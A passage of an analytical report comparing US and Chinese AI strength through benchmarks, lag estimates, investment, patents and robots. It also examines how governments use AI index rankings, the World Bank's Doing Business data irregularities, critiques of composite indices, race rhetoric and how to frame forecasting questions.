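The average gap is 20 points when each domain has equal weight, but 14 when each benchmark has equal weight, because mathematics then counts three times. An index of only science and mathematics would show a gap of about 4 points and could support a headline about parity. But both models get nearly everything right in mathematics, so those tests can no longer show which one is better.

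CAISI weights the domains equally but uses a statistical model instead of a plain average. It scores GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times higher. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

### How many months behind

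Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of scoring scales that have no true zero, because it depends only on when American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

But a lag can also be defined in several ways. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that models arrive in steps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. An analyst can match it to the American model just below or just above, or fit a smooth line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines.

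Estimates of China's lag in 2025 based on Epoch AI's scores vary with the date and method of comparison. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 145.3 on its release in late July. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March, and OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in mid-April, so the Chinese model was three or four months behind. Three leading Chinese models released later that year scored about the same as Qwen3-235B, and by the end of December the lag had grown to eight or nine months. The best American model then led by 8.7 points. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8.7 points takes seven and a half months.

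The estimates for 2026 differ for similar reasons, and also because the testers chose different tasks. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks implied about two. CAISI has a government's interest in the result, but it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no developer could have trained on. In cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found recent open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten through most of 2025, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reported. (Developers of open models publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so anyone can download and run it.)

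A lag can shrink in months without shrinking in capability. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, but by 8 points. At the earlier pace of progress, gaining 8 points would have taken nearly seven months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four and probably six months behind, and wrote that this was fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

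All these comparisons use released models. If an American company tests a model privately for three months and a Chinese company releases its model immediately, the public record understates the American lead by three months.

### The measures side by side

The measures cover inputs (the resources that go into AI), outputs (what companies and researchers produce with those resources) and use (what people and firms do with the results). A ratio above 1 means the United States is ahead.

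| Measure | Type | United States | China | Ratio, US to China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment | Input | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Data centres | Input | 5,427 | 449 | 12 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Public AI supercomputers | Input | 41 (all North America) | 85 | 0.5 at most | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Data centres' share of generating capacity | Input | Higher than China's | 0.72% | No figure | 2026 | 刘 |
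| Best model, Arena rating | Output | 1,527 | 1,488 | 56 votes to 44 | November 2026 | IT之家 |
| Best model, Artificial Analysis index | Output | 65 | 47 | 1.4 | December 2026 | 虎嗅网 |
| Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Output | – | 8 months | – | April 2026 | CAISI |
| Notable models released | Output | 59 | 35 | 1.7 | 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| Papers among the 100 most cited | Output | 46 | 41 | 1.1 | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
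| AI patents granted | Output | 15,920 | 97,990 | 0.16 | 2024 | Stanford HAI |
| New industrial robots, share of world | Use | 46% at most | 54% | 0.85 at most | 2024 | Fierce Network |
| Humanoid robots shipped, share of world | Use | 11.3% at most | 88.7% | 0.13 at most | 2025 | 刘 |
| Downloads of open models | Use | Behind | Ahead | No figure | 2026 | 刘 |

(The limits on America's robot shares assume that every robot outside China was American. The real industrial share must be far below 46%, since Japan, Germany and South Korea also buy many robots.)

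### Money, chips and power

The investment ratio of 23 leaves out Chinese state money. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) cites an estimate that government guidance funds deployed $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, an average of $38 billion a year. Even if China had spent an additional $38 billion on AI in 2025, its total would have been about $50 billion, and the American lead would still have been almost six to one. Recent spending may have been above average, and guidance funds are not the only form of state support, so the true ratio could be lower.

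The best measure of computing capacity would be a count of AI chips by country. Stanford HAI counts chips only by designer, such as Nvidia or Huawei, and the available substitutes rank countries differently. The data-centre count puts China behind Germany and Britain, because a small server building counts as much as a giant AI campus. The supercomputer count puts China ahead, but it covers only systems that are at least partly public, and the largest American AI companies mostly use private ones.

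Other evidence points to a large American lead in computing. ISTIC admits that China trails in computing capacity, and 刘 reports that the United States had more than 80% of the world's venture investment in computing infrastructure in 2025. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that a leading American lab has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. Counts by location would still miss chips that companies use abroad. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, they count toward Malaysia's total even though they are used for a Chinese model.

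A model's capability does not rise in proportion to the computation used to train it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took 33 times as much computation to train as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which came out two months later. Their capability scores were 147.4 and 145.3, a difference of about two months of progress. Epoch labels both estimates of computation speculative, but even with a large error, the gap in computation would be striking next to the small gap in capability. The Chinese model may have had a more efficient design, or its developers may have benefited from releasing it later, after learning from others' work.

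China is better placed on one input, electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and 刘 reports that its grid has relatively ample room for new data centres. But spare power is of little use without chips. Another power station would add no computing capacity in a country that has electricity for 10 million AI chips but owns only 2 million, while it could add a great deal in a country with chips waiting for a grid connection.

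### Models, papers and patents

Epoch AI's staff choose the notable models based on criteria such as record performance, historical importance or many citations, and the count changes as they add older models. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. A later snapshot had 59 and 35, though the ratio stayed at 1.7. The count also weights every model equally. Alibaba had 11 notable models in 2025 and Anthropic had 7, but an Anthropic model led the Arena ranking in March 2026.

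In research, which country leads depends on how selective the measure is. In 2024 China had 2.4 times the American share of AI publications and 1.6 times the American share of citations, but the United States still had more of the 100 most-cited papers, with 46 to China's 41. In 2021 the count was 64 to 33. Replacing three of the American papers in the 2024 list with Chinese ones would put China ahead. Stanford HAI's publication data cover only work in English, and 39% of the publications for 2024 have no known country.

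China's lead in patents was nearly three to one in the Vibrancy Tool's 2023 figures and is six to one in the newer data for 2024. Worldwide grants rose by only 8.2% that year, so most of the difference probably comes from a change in how Stanford counts patents. China now leads per head too, with 6.95 per 100,000 people against 4.68, although it trailed per head on the older figures. (Stanford HAI's text gives 15,290 American patents, but the chart and the percentage beside it both fit 15,920.)

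Patent counts also don't measure quality. American patents received 52% of all citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, and Chinese ones received 30%. Part of this gap is due to age, because the American share of grants peaked in 2015 and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Stanford HAI tracked patents by years since publication, which allows for age, and found that 44% of Chinese patents remained uncited, compared with 19% of American ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of influence because patent examiners and applicants mostly cite work from their own country.

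### Downloads, prices and robots

Download counts favour China partly because they exclude the leading American models, which their developers offer only as a paid or hosted service. On GitHub, American AI projects have 30 million stars (a form of bookmark) and Chinese ones have 9 million. That count understates Chinese activity, since many Chinese developers use domestic sites such as Gitee.

Actual use would be a better measure than downloads. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model was the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, with about 85 trillion tokens (word fragments) in 30 days. But OpenRouter's data excludes use of ChatGPT and use through direct contracts with Anthropic. The service also probably attracts developers who compare prices, which would favour cheaper models.

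Price comparisons depend on whether price is measured per token or per task. 刘 reports that leading Chinese models charge about a quarter as much per token as similar American ones. But 虎嗅网 reports an average cost per task of $5.08 for the Chinese model GLM-5.4 and $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which also scored higher. Both can be right, because a model that charges a quarter as much per token costs five times as much per task if it needs twenty times as many tokens.

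China has a solid lead in industrial robots, but many of these robots repeat fixed movements with little or no AI. The figures therefore measure how automated China's factories are, and perhaps how easily they could adopt better AI later. China's 88.7% share of humanoid robots comes from a very young market, where a few large orders can change the percentage.

### Three readings of the race

People who see a wide American lead usually base their argument on inputs. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments. AI also now does part of the research, and 虎嗅网 reports that the share of research and development led by Claude at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26%. If better models speed up work on their successors, a lead of a few months could grow by itself. The December results on the Artificial Analysis index fit this argument, as does Epoch AI's finding that every model at the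 frontier from 2023 to 2025 was American.

The argument for a growing American lead is weakest where it infers outputs from inputs. The United States has had more money and chips for years, yet China's lag did not grow steadily over that period. Chinese companies may be able to remain only some months behind as long as they can learn from published methods and from the answers of American models. The argument therefore needs evidence that each extra unit of computing now produces more progress than before, or that following has become harder.

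The case for near parity was strongest between July and October 2026. When Kimi K3 appeared, it trailed only the two newest American models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. In October, China Daily cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen from 15% to about 3% within the year. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University put the lag at two to three months. China also has dozens of strong labs, compared with America's three leading ones, according to Gul (2026) in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, so one company's failure would matter less in China.

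For many buyers, this reading is right even now. A company that wants a chatbot for customer questions will hardly notice the advantage of a model that users prefer 52% or 56% of the time, and it may value a model it can run on its own computers. The reading is much weaker for difficult or dangerous tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the same model, Kimi K3, was significantly below the newest frontier models. A six-month lead could decide a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks, even if ordinary users saw no difference.

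The remaining interpretation is that each country leads in different domains. This doesn't require a common scale for comparing, for example, robots with language models. The United States leads in investment, computing and the most capable general models, while China leads in patents, robots and open models. Their models also have different strengths. 刘 describes the United States as ahead in programming, agents and mathematical reasoning, and China as strong in video generation.

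Some of these leads are brief. In July, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). By the beginning of August, IT之家 reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was back in first place, by 29 points. Also, given enough measures, almost any country will lead on one of them, as Luxembourg's per-head scores show.

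The division matters most if a lead in one domain doesn't help a country catch up in another. If very capable models can soon design better robots and run factories, America's lead in models could erode China's lead in manufacturing. If progress depends instead on building many machines, power lines and production lines, China could get more economic output from six-month-old models than the United States gets from the newest ones.

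## What policymakers and forecasters do with rankings

Mousavizadeh told Zicari that three governments had asked for the work that became the Global AI Index, to help them set and track their AI strategies. Countries have since included target ranks in such strategies, and ministers quote ranks when they argue about their country's standing. Mousavizadeh presented the index's first edition with a forecast that China would soon overtake the United States.

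### Target ranks in national strategies

When Turkey launched its first national AI strategy in 2021, the industry minister said it aimed to make the country "one of the top 20 countries on international AI indices", according to TR Monitor's *The National AI Strategy is launched*. The deadline was the end of 2025, but the minister did not say which index would count. Turkish Minute reports that Oxford Insights ranked Turkey 53rd of 195 countries in 2025, and that the strategy expired without a final account of its main targets. The vice president has instead cited a rise in "global AI indices" from 44th in 2021 to 34th at the end of 2024, Daily Sabah reported. Turkey missed the target on either figure, but a government that does not name an index in advance can later choose the one that looks best.

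Thailand set a target for its place in a specific index. The Investor's *Thailand accelerates implementation of national AI strategy* reports a plan to rise from 59th place in 2021 to the top 50 by 2025, and *Deep Dive into Thailand's AI Readiness*, on a Thai government site, identifies the ranking as the Government AI Readiness Index. But in 2025, the target year, Oxford Insights changed the index's pillars and central question. A fair check of Thailand's progress would need its 2021 rank under the new method.

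Vietnam shows how a country can climb a ranking by doing what the index measures. It once rose 14 places in the same index, and a science ministry official credited its new national AI strategy, according to VnExpress' *Vietnam climbs 14 places in AI readiness ranking*. Having a strategy was one of the indicators, with a nominal weight of one twelfth in the 2024 edition. If the weight was the same when Vietnam issued its strategy, publishing it could have added 8.3 points. Vietnam scored 51.8 that year and the global average was 47.7, so without those points it would have been below average. The score would have risen as soon as the strategy was published, while any improvement in the government's use of AI would have come later.

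### Ranks in speeches and official papers

At Davos, India's technology minister cited Stanford's ranking of India as third overall. He also claimed third place for AI penetration and second for AI talent, according to NDTV's *India In First Group Of AI Powers*. The Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026), a government paper published the next month, describes India as "in the first group of AI-ready nations" and lists the country's results in three indices.

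| Index | India's result in the government paper | What the index measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2025 edition | 3rd | AI activity, development and impact |
| Oxford Insights, 2025 | 27th, with 66.55 points | Ability of governments to use AI for the public |
| International Monetary Fund | 49.3 points, against an average of 42.1 for emerging and developing economies | Preparedness of economies for AI |

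Only Stanford's index, the one that does not measure readiness, puts India near the top. The paper does not give India's rank on the IMF's index and compares India there only with emerging and developing economies. Angel One's *Clearly in The First Group* names the United States, Denmark and Singapore as that index's leaders. The paper also uses a more modest phrase, "relatively well-positioned", which all three results support.

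The UK government has made similar claims based on single measures. Its *National AI Strategy* (2021) called the country "a global superpower in AI" and noted that it ranked third for private investment in AI companies in 2020, behind the United States and China. Its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) called Britain the world's third-largest AI market. Such claims are easier to check than a composite score because they involve no weights. But ranking third does not show how far Britain is behind China, so the rank alone does not establish that Britain is a superpower.

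### Whether governments change policy to climb

The best evidence comes from outside AI. From the mid-2000s, the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries on how quickly and cheaply companies could start up, get permits, pay taxes and enforce contracts. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) studied how governments responded.

Many governments treated the rank as a goal. Among 26 countries whose senior officials discussed it in the English-language press in 2016, half had publicly committed to reaching a specific rank. Russia planned to move from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 countries had reform committees that used the Bank's indicators.

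| 2007–2014 | With a reform committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank over the period | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Countries with committees gained nearly twice as many places per reform as countries without them, which suggests that they chose reforms partly to improve their rank. The committees may not have caused this, though. The two groups started from similar ranks and incomes, but governments that cared more about the ranking were probably more likely to set up a committee.

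Doshi and colleagues also tested whether reform sped up in 2006, when the Bank began publishing a full ranking. After allowing for the existing trend, they found that the cost of starting a business fell by about an extra 5% in a year and the number of procedures by about 2%. In their model, these effects would grow over time to about 15% and 9%. The statistical evidence for both is weak, and the time needed to start a business showed no clear break. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes any effect of the ranking hard to isolate.

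An experiment with 150 American investment professionals isolated the effect of rank more cleanly. All of them saw the same economic figures for an unnamed emerging economy. Some also learned that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, others that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the group that saw the rank of 130th was about one point less willing to recommend investing than either of the other groups. The difference between the group that saw 30th and the control group was 0.15 points, too small to distinguish from chance. If this holds more widely, governments have more reason to avoid a bad rank than to pursue a good one.

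A better rank does not necessarily mean better conditions. Doshi and colleagues describe a study that compared the Bank's measures of rules on paper with what companies reported in surveys and found the two largely unrelated. AI indices have the same weakness when they count strategies or laws, because a government can pass a law to raise its count and never enforce it.

### How China kept 78th place

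*Doing Business* also shows what can happen when a ranking matters to powerful governments. The Bank hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate irregularities in two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that the final draft of the 2018 edition put China 85th, down from 78th. China's score had improved, but countries with similar scores had improved more.

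The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase with its members, including China, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president asked what would happen if China's data included Hong Kong's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive and now head of the IMF, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries.

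Staff then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and that they could change with the "least damage" to the rest of the report. They changed three, on starting a business, credit law and taxes. China gained almost a point and returned to 78th. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Machen and colleagues say their review does not imply improper conduct by Chinese officials.

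In the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, World Bank staff altered Saudi Arabia's data so that it would replace Jordan as the most improved country, even though a staff member sent to check Jordan's figures had found them correct. The Bank later published corrected results (Taipei Times, 2020; Udayavani, *WB comes out with corrected Doing Business rankings*; Lokmat Times).

| Economy | Edition | Published rank | Corrected rank |
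|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16 | 16 |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | 34 | 28 |

The irregularities had lowered Azerbaijan's rank. The World Bank ended the series in September 2021, as reported in Khusoko's *World Bank discontinues Ease of Doing Business report* (2021).

The correction lowered China's score by only 0.8 points, from 65.3 to 64.5, but China fell seven places because many countries had similar scores. Scores in AI rankings are also close together. In the 2025 edition of Stanford's ranking, an extra 0.8 points would lift Japan from ninth to fifth.

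Robustness audits, which treat the data as correct, would probably have missed the changes. The irregularities became known because members of the *Doing Business* team reported them to managers, according to Lokmat Times. The Bank then reviewed five editions, checking every change made to the data after it was circulated internally and before it was published. If an AI index kept a public record of such late changes, outsiders could check them too.

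The errors could also spread to other publishers' indices that used the data. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, these included the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index and two indices of economic freedom.

Most publishers of AI rankings do not lend money to governments, so they face less pressure of this kind. But the World Bank also sold advice to countries it ranked, including Saudi Arabia, and a consultancy that ranks its own government clients would have a similar conflict of interest. The Bank's replacement for *Doing Business*, called Business Ready, publishes all 1,200 indicators for each economy, according to fDi Intelligence. This makes unusual figures easier to find, though it does not remove the pressure.

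### One number or many

World Bank staff deliberately gave each country a single rank in *Doing Business*. In a 2005 paper quoted by Doshi and colleagues, they argued that politicians and journalists understood a single rank easily and that it therefore created pressure to reform. Between 2010 and 2017, *Doing Business* received 65% of online media mentions among eight rankings of business conditions. Rankings can also improve the data, because countries that want to be included have a reason to supply missing figures. The Global Innovation Index, for example, excludes countries with too many gaps.

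The economist Martin Ravallion is more sceptical. His *Mashup Indices of Development* (2011) uses "mashup index" for a composite whose builders choose the indicators and weights with little guidance from theory. He objects most to the trade-offs hidden in the formula. In the 2010 version of the Human Development Index, one extra year of life expectancy was worth about 50 cents of income per person in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. The builders probably did not intend this trade-off, which followed from how they scaled and multiplied the components, much as Stanford's 2024 weights made a first national AI strategy worth about $81 billion of private investment.

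Ravallion quotes Marlier and Atkinson's warning that a composite index can conceal "the resolution of what is at heart a political problem". How much a country should value AI safety research relative to new data centres is such a problem. When four experts settle it by assigning points, readers may mistake their judgement for a measurement.

He also doubts the usual defence that other weights give nearly the same ranking. For *Doing Business*, the ranking from one alternative method correlated with the published one at 0.98, yet a country fell from about 50th to 80th. He discusses an alternative to composites, a "dashboard" that shows each indicator separately and leaves the weighting to the reader.

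But a publisher that refuses to combine its indicators cannot stop others from combining them. The European Union published a short list of 14 economic indicators for its members, and the *Financial Times* turned them into a league table. A newspaper may choose its weights with less care than a research institute would. Andrea Saltelli, who worked on the OECD handbook, gave the *Financial Times* example in *Of apples and oranges* (Saltelli, 2006), a talk drawn from his paper *Composite Indicators between Analysis and Advocacy* (2007).

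Saltelli places composites on a range from academic analysis to advocacy, and judges each by how well it serves its purpose. By that standard, a single score can be good enough to alert a parliament that its country lags. It is a poor guide to what the country should do next, because one country with 20 points may need chips while another with the same score needs engineers. A minister making that decision needs the dashboard.

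### Rankings and the language of a race

A ranking of countries fits easily into talk of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said at a congressional hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence", and argues that this framing has weakened American regulation.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the risks of describing AI development as a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). A government or company that believes it is in a race may cut corners on safety, and rivals who both expect conflict may make it more likely. The language can have these effects even if there is no race at first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), but warns that China may feel compelled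 to try if the idea of a race takes hold.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a race between the United States and China began as "a fiction", and that the real race is among mostly American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea in Washington, drawing on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Companies that benefit from light regulation stand to gain from the comparison with China.

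The counterargument is that the competition is real, whatever people call it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric "reflects real shifts in strategy". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* reports that Xi Jinping told officials in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and in 2025 called AI a strategic technology. In the 2025 speech he also warned of "unprecedented risks", so the evidence does not point only to a race.

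Both sides can be right, because countries can compete for chips, talent and markets without pursuing the same goal. A composite index cannot show whether they share a goal, since it would rank one country above another even if they wanted entirely different things from AI. A country can rise in a ranking only if another falls, so rankings also make every gain look like another country's loss, even though two countries can both benefit from better medicines or safer software.

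### Scoring a forecast from 2020

In the January 2020 interview with Zicari, Mousavizadeh said that the United States had scored almost twice as highly as China, but that experts predicted China would overtake it in five to ten years on current growth, which would be between January 2025 and January 2030.

The forecast has not come true so far on the index's own ranking, where China was still second in the 2025 edition. Growing at a steady rate from half the American score to parity in ten years would have brought China to about 70% of the American score by the end of 2024, but its score in the 2024 edition was 54% of the American one. The comparison is rough because the index, which had 150 indicators and 54 countries in 2019, has changed several times since. But the United States led on all seven dimensions in 2024, so China seems unlikely to overtake it on this index by January 2030 without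 a large change in the data or the method.

The forecast can't be called wrong yet, since three years of the window remain. It may never be clearly right or wrong, because it included no measure for judging it. China already leads in AI patents and industrial robots, so a supporter could call the forecast correct, while a critic could point to investment or the most capable models.

It also gave no probability, and "experts predict" could mean 55% or 95%, so the forecast cannot be scored in the usual way. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave a 70% chance that China would overtake in time would score 0.09 if it did and 0.49 if it did not.

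### Whether scores predict later outcomes

A forecaster might still use an index as evidence about the future if high scores tended to be followed by better results. Robustness tests do not show whether they are, because a stable ranking can be useless for prediction.

Economists have found that *Doing Business* ranks predict foreign investment. Doshi and colleagues caution that this does not show the ranks measure business conditions well. Investors may respond to the rank itself, as they did in the experiment, so a wrong rank could partly cause the investment it predicts.

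A useful test of an AI index would compare it with a simple baseline. Private investment in 2019 probably predicts private investment in 2025 fairly well, because rich countries with large technology sectors tend to keep them. An index that includes investment would therefore seem to predict it too, so the test should check whether the full score predicts 2025 investment better than the 2019 figure alone. Ravallion suggests using such links to outcomes to set the weights, which would give them a basis other than the index builders' opinions.

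In 2024 the Global AI Index gave China 54 points and the United States 100, yet in the summer of 2026 the best Chinese model was nearly level with the best American one on Arena. Someone who had read the index as a forecast of model quality would have expected a larger gap. This is only one case, and the gap has since widened again, but it is a reason for caution about using the index that way.

### A forecast question that resolves on an index

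A forecasting platform might ask whether India will still rank third in the next edition of Stanford's tool. India's rank could change because of events in the world or because Stanford changes its formula. The second risk is considerable, since different versions of the method have ranked India fourth, fifth and seventh for the same year.

A forecaster can separate the two by first asking what the old formula would show on the new data. In an invented example, there is an 80% chance that the old formula would keep India third, and a 60% chance that Stanford revises the formula. If it does, the new formula places India third in 60% of the cases where the old one would have, and in 10% of the cases where the old one would not.

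| Result under the old formula | Stanford keeps the formula (40%) | Stanford revises it (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| India third (80%) | Yes: 32% | Yes: 28.8%; no: 19.2% |
| India not third (20%) | No: 8% | Yes: 1.2%; no: 10.8% |

The chance of a "yes" is 32 + 28.8 + 1.2 = 62%. Of the 38% chance of a "no", 19.2 points come from cases where India would have kept its place under the old formula but loses it because of the revision. A forecaster who thought only about India's AI sector would have said 80%, which is 18 points too high. The revision changes the answer 20.4% of the time, counting changes in both directions.

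A forecasting question about a raw measure avoids most of these problems. One example is whether Indian AI companies will receive more private investment than South Korean ones in 2027, according to the first AI Index report to publish both figures. The answer doesn't depend on weights, scaling, or growth in the United States. If the definition has a 10% chance of changing, and a change would reverse the answer one time in five, there is only a 2% chance that the change decides the result.

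Raw measures are safer but can still be revised, as China's robot density and Epoch AI's model counts later were. A forecasting question should therefore specify the source, the definition, the date and whether later corrections count. It should also include a fallback in case the source disappears. When the World Bank ended *Doing Business*, any forecast about a country's rank in the 2025 edition could no longer be resolved.

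A question about a raw measure such as investment covers only one part of AI strength. For a broader picture, a forecaster can ask separate questions about investment, computing power, model quality and adoption, and report a probability for each. For the overtaking forecast, one question could be whether the best Chinese model will have a higher Arena rating than the best American one on 1 January 2030. The outcome would be clear even if people disagreed about how much it mattered.
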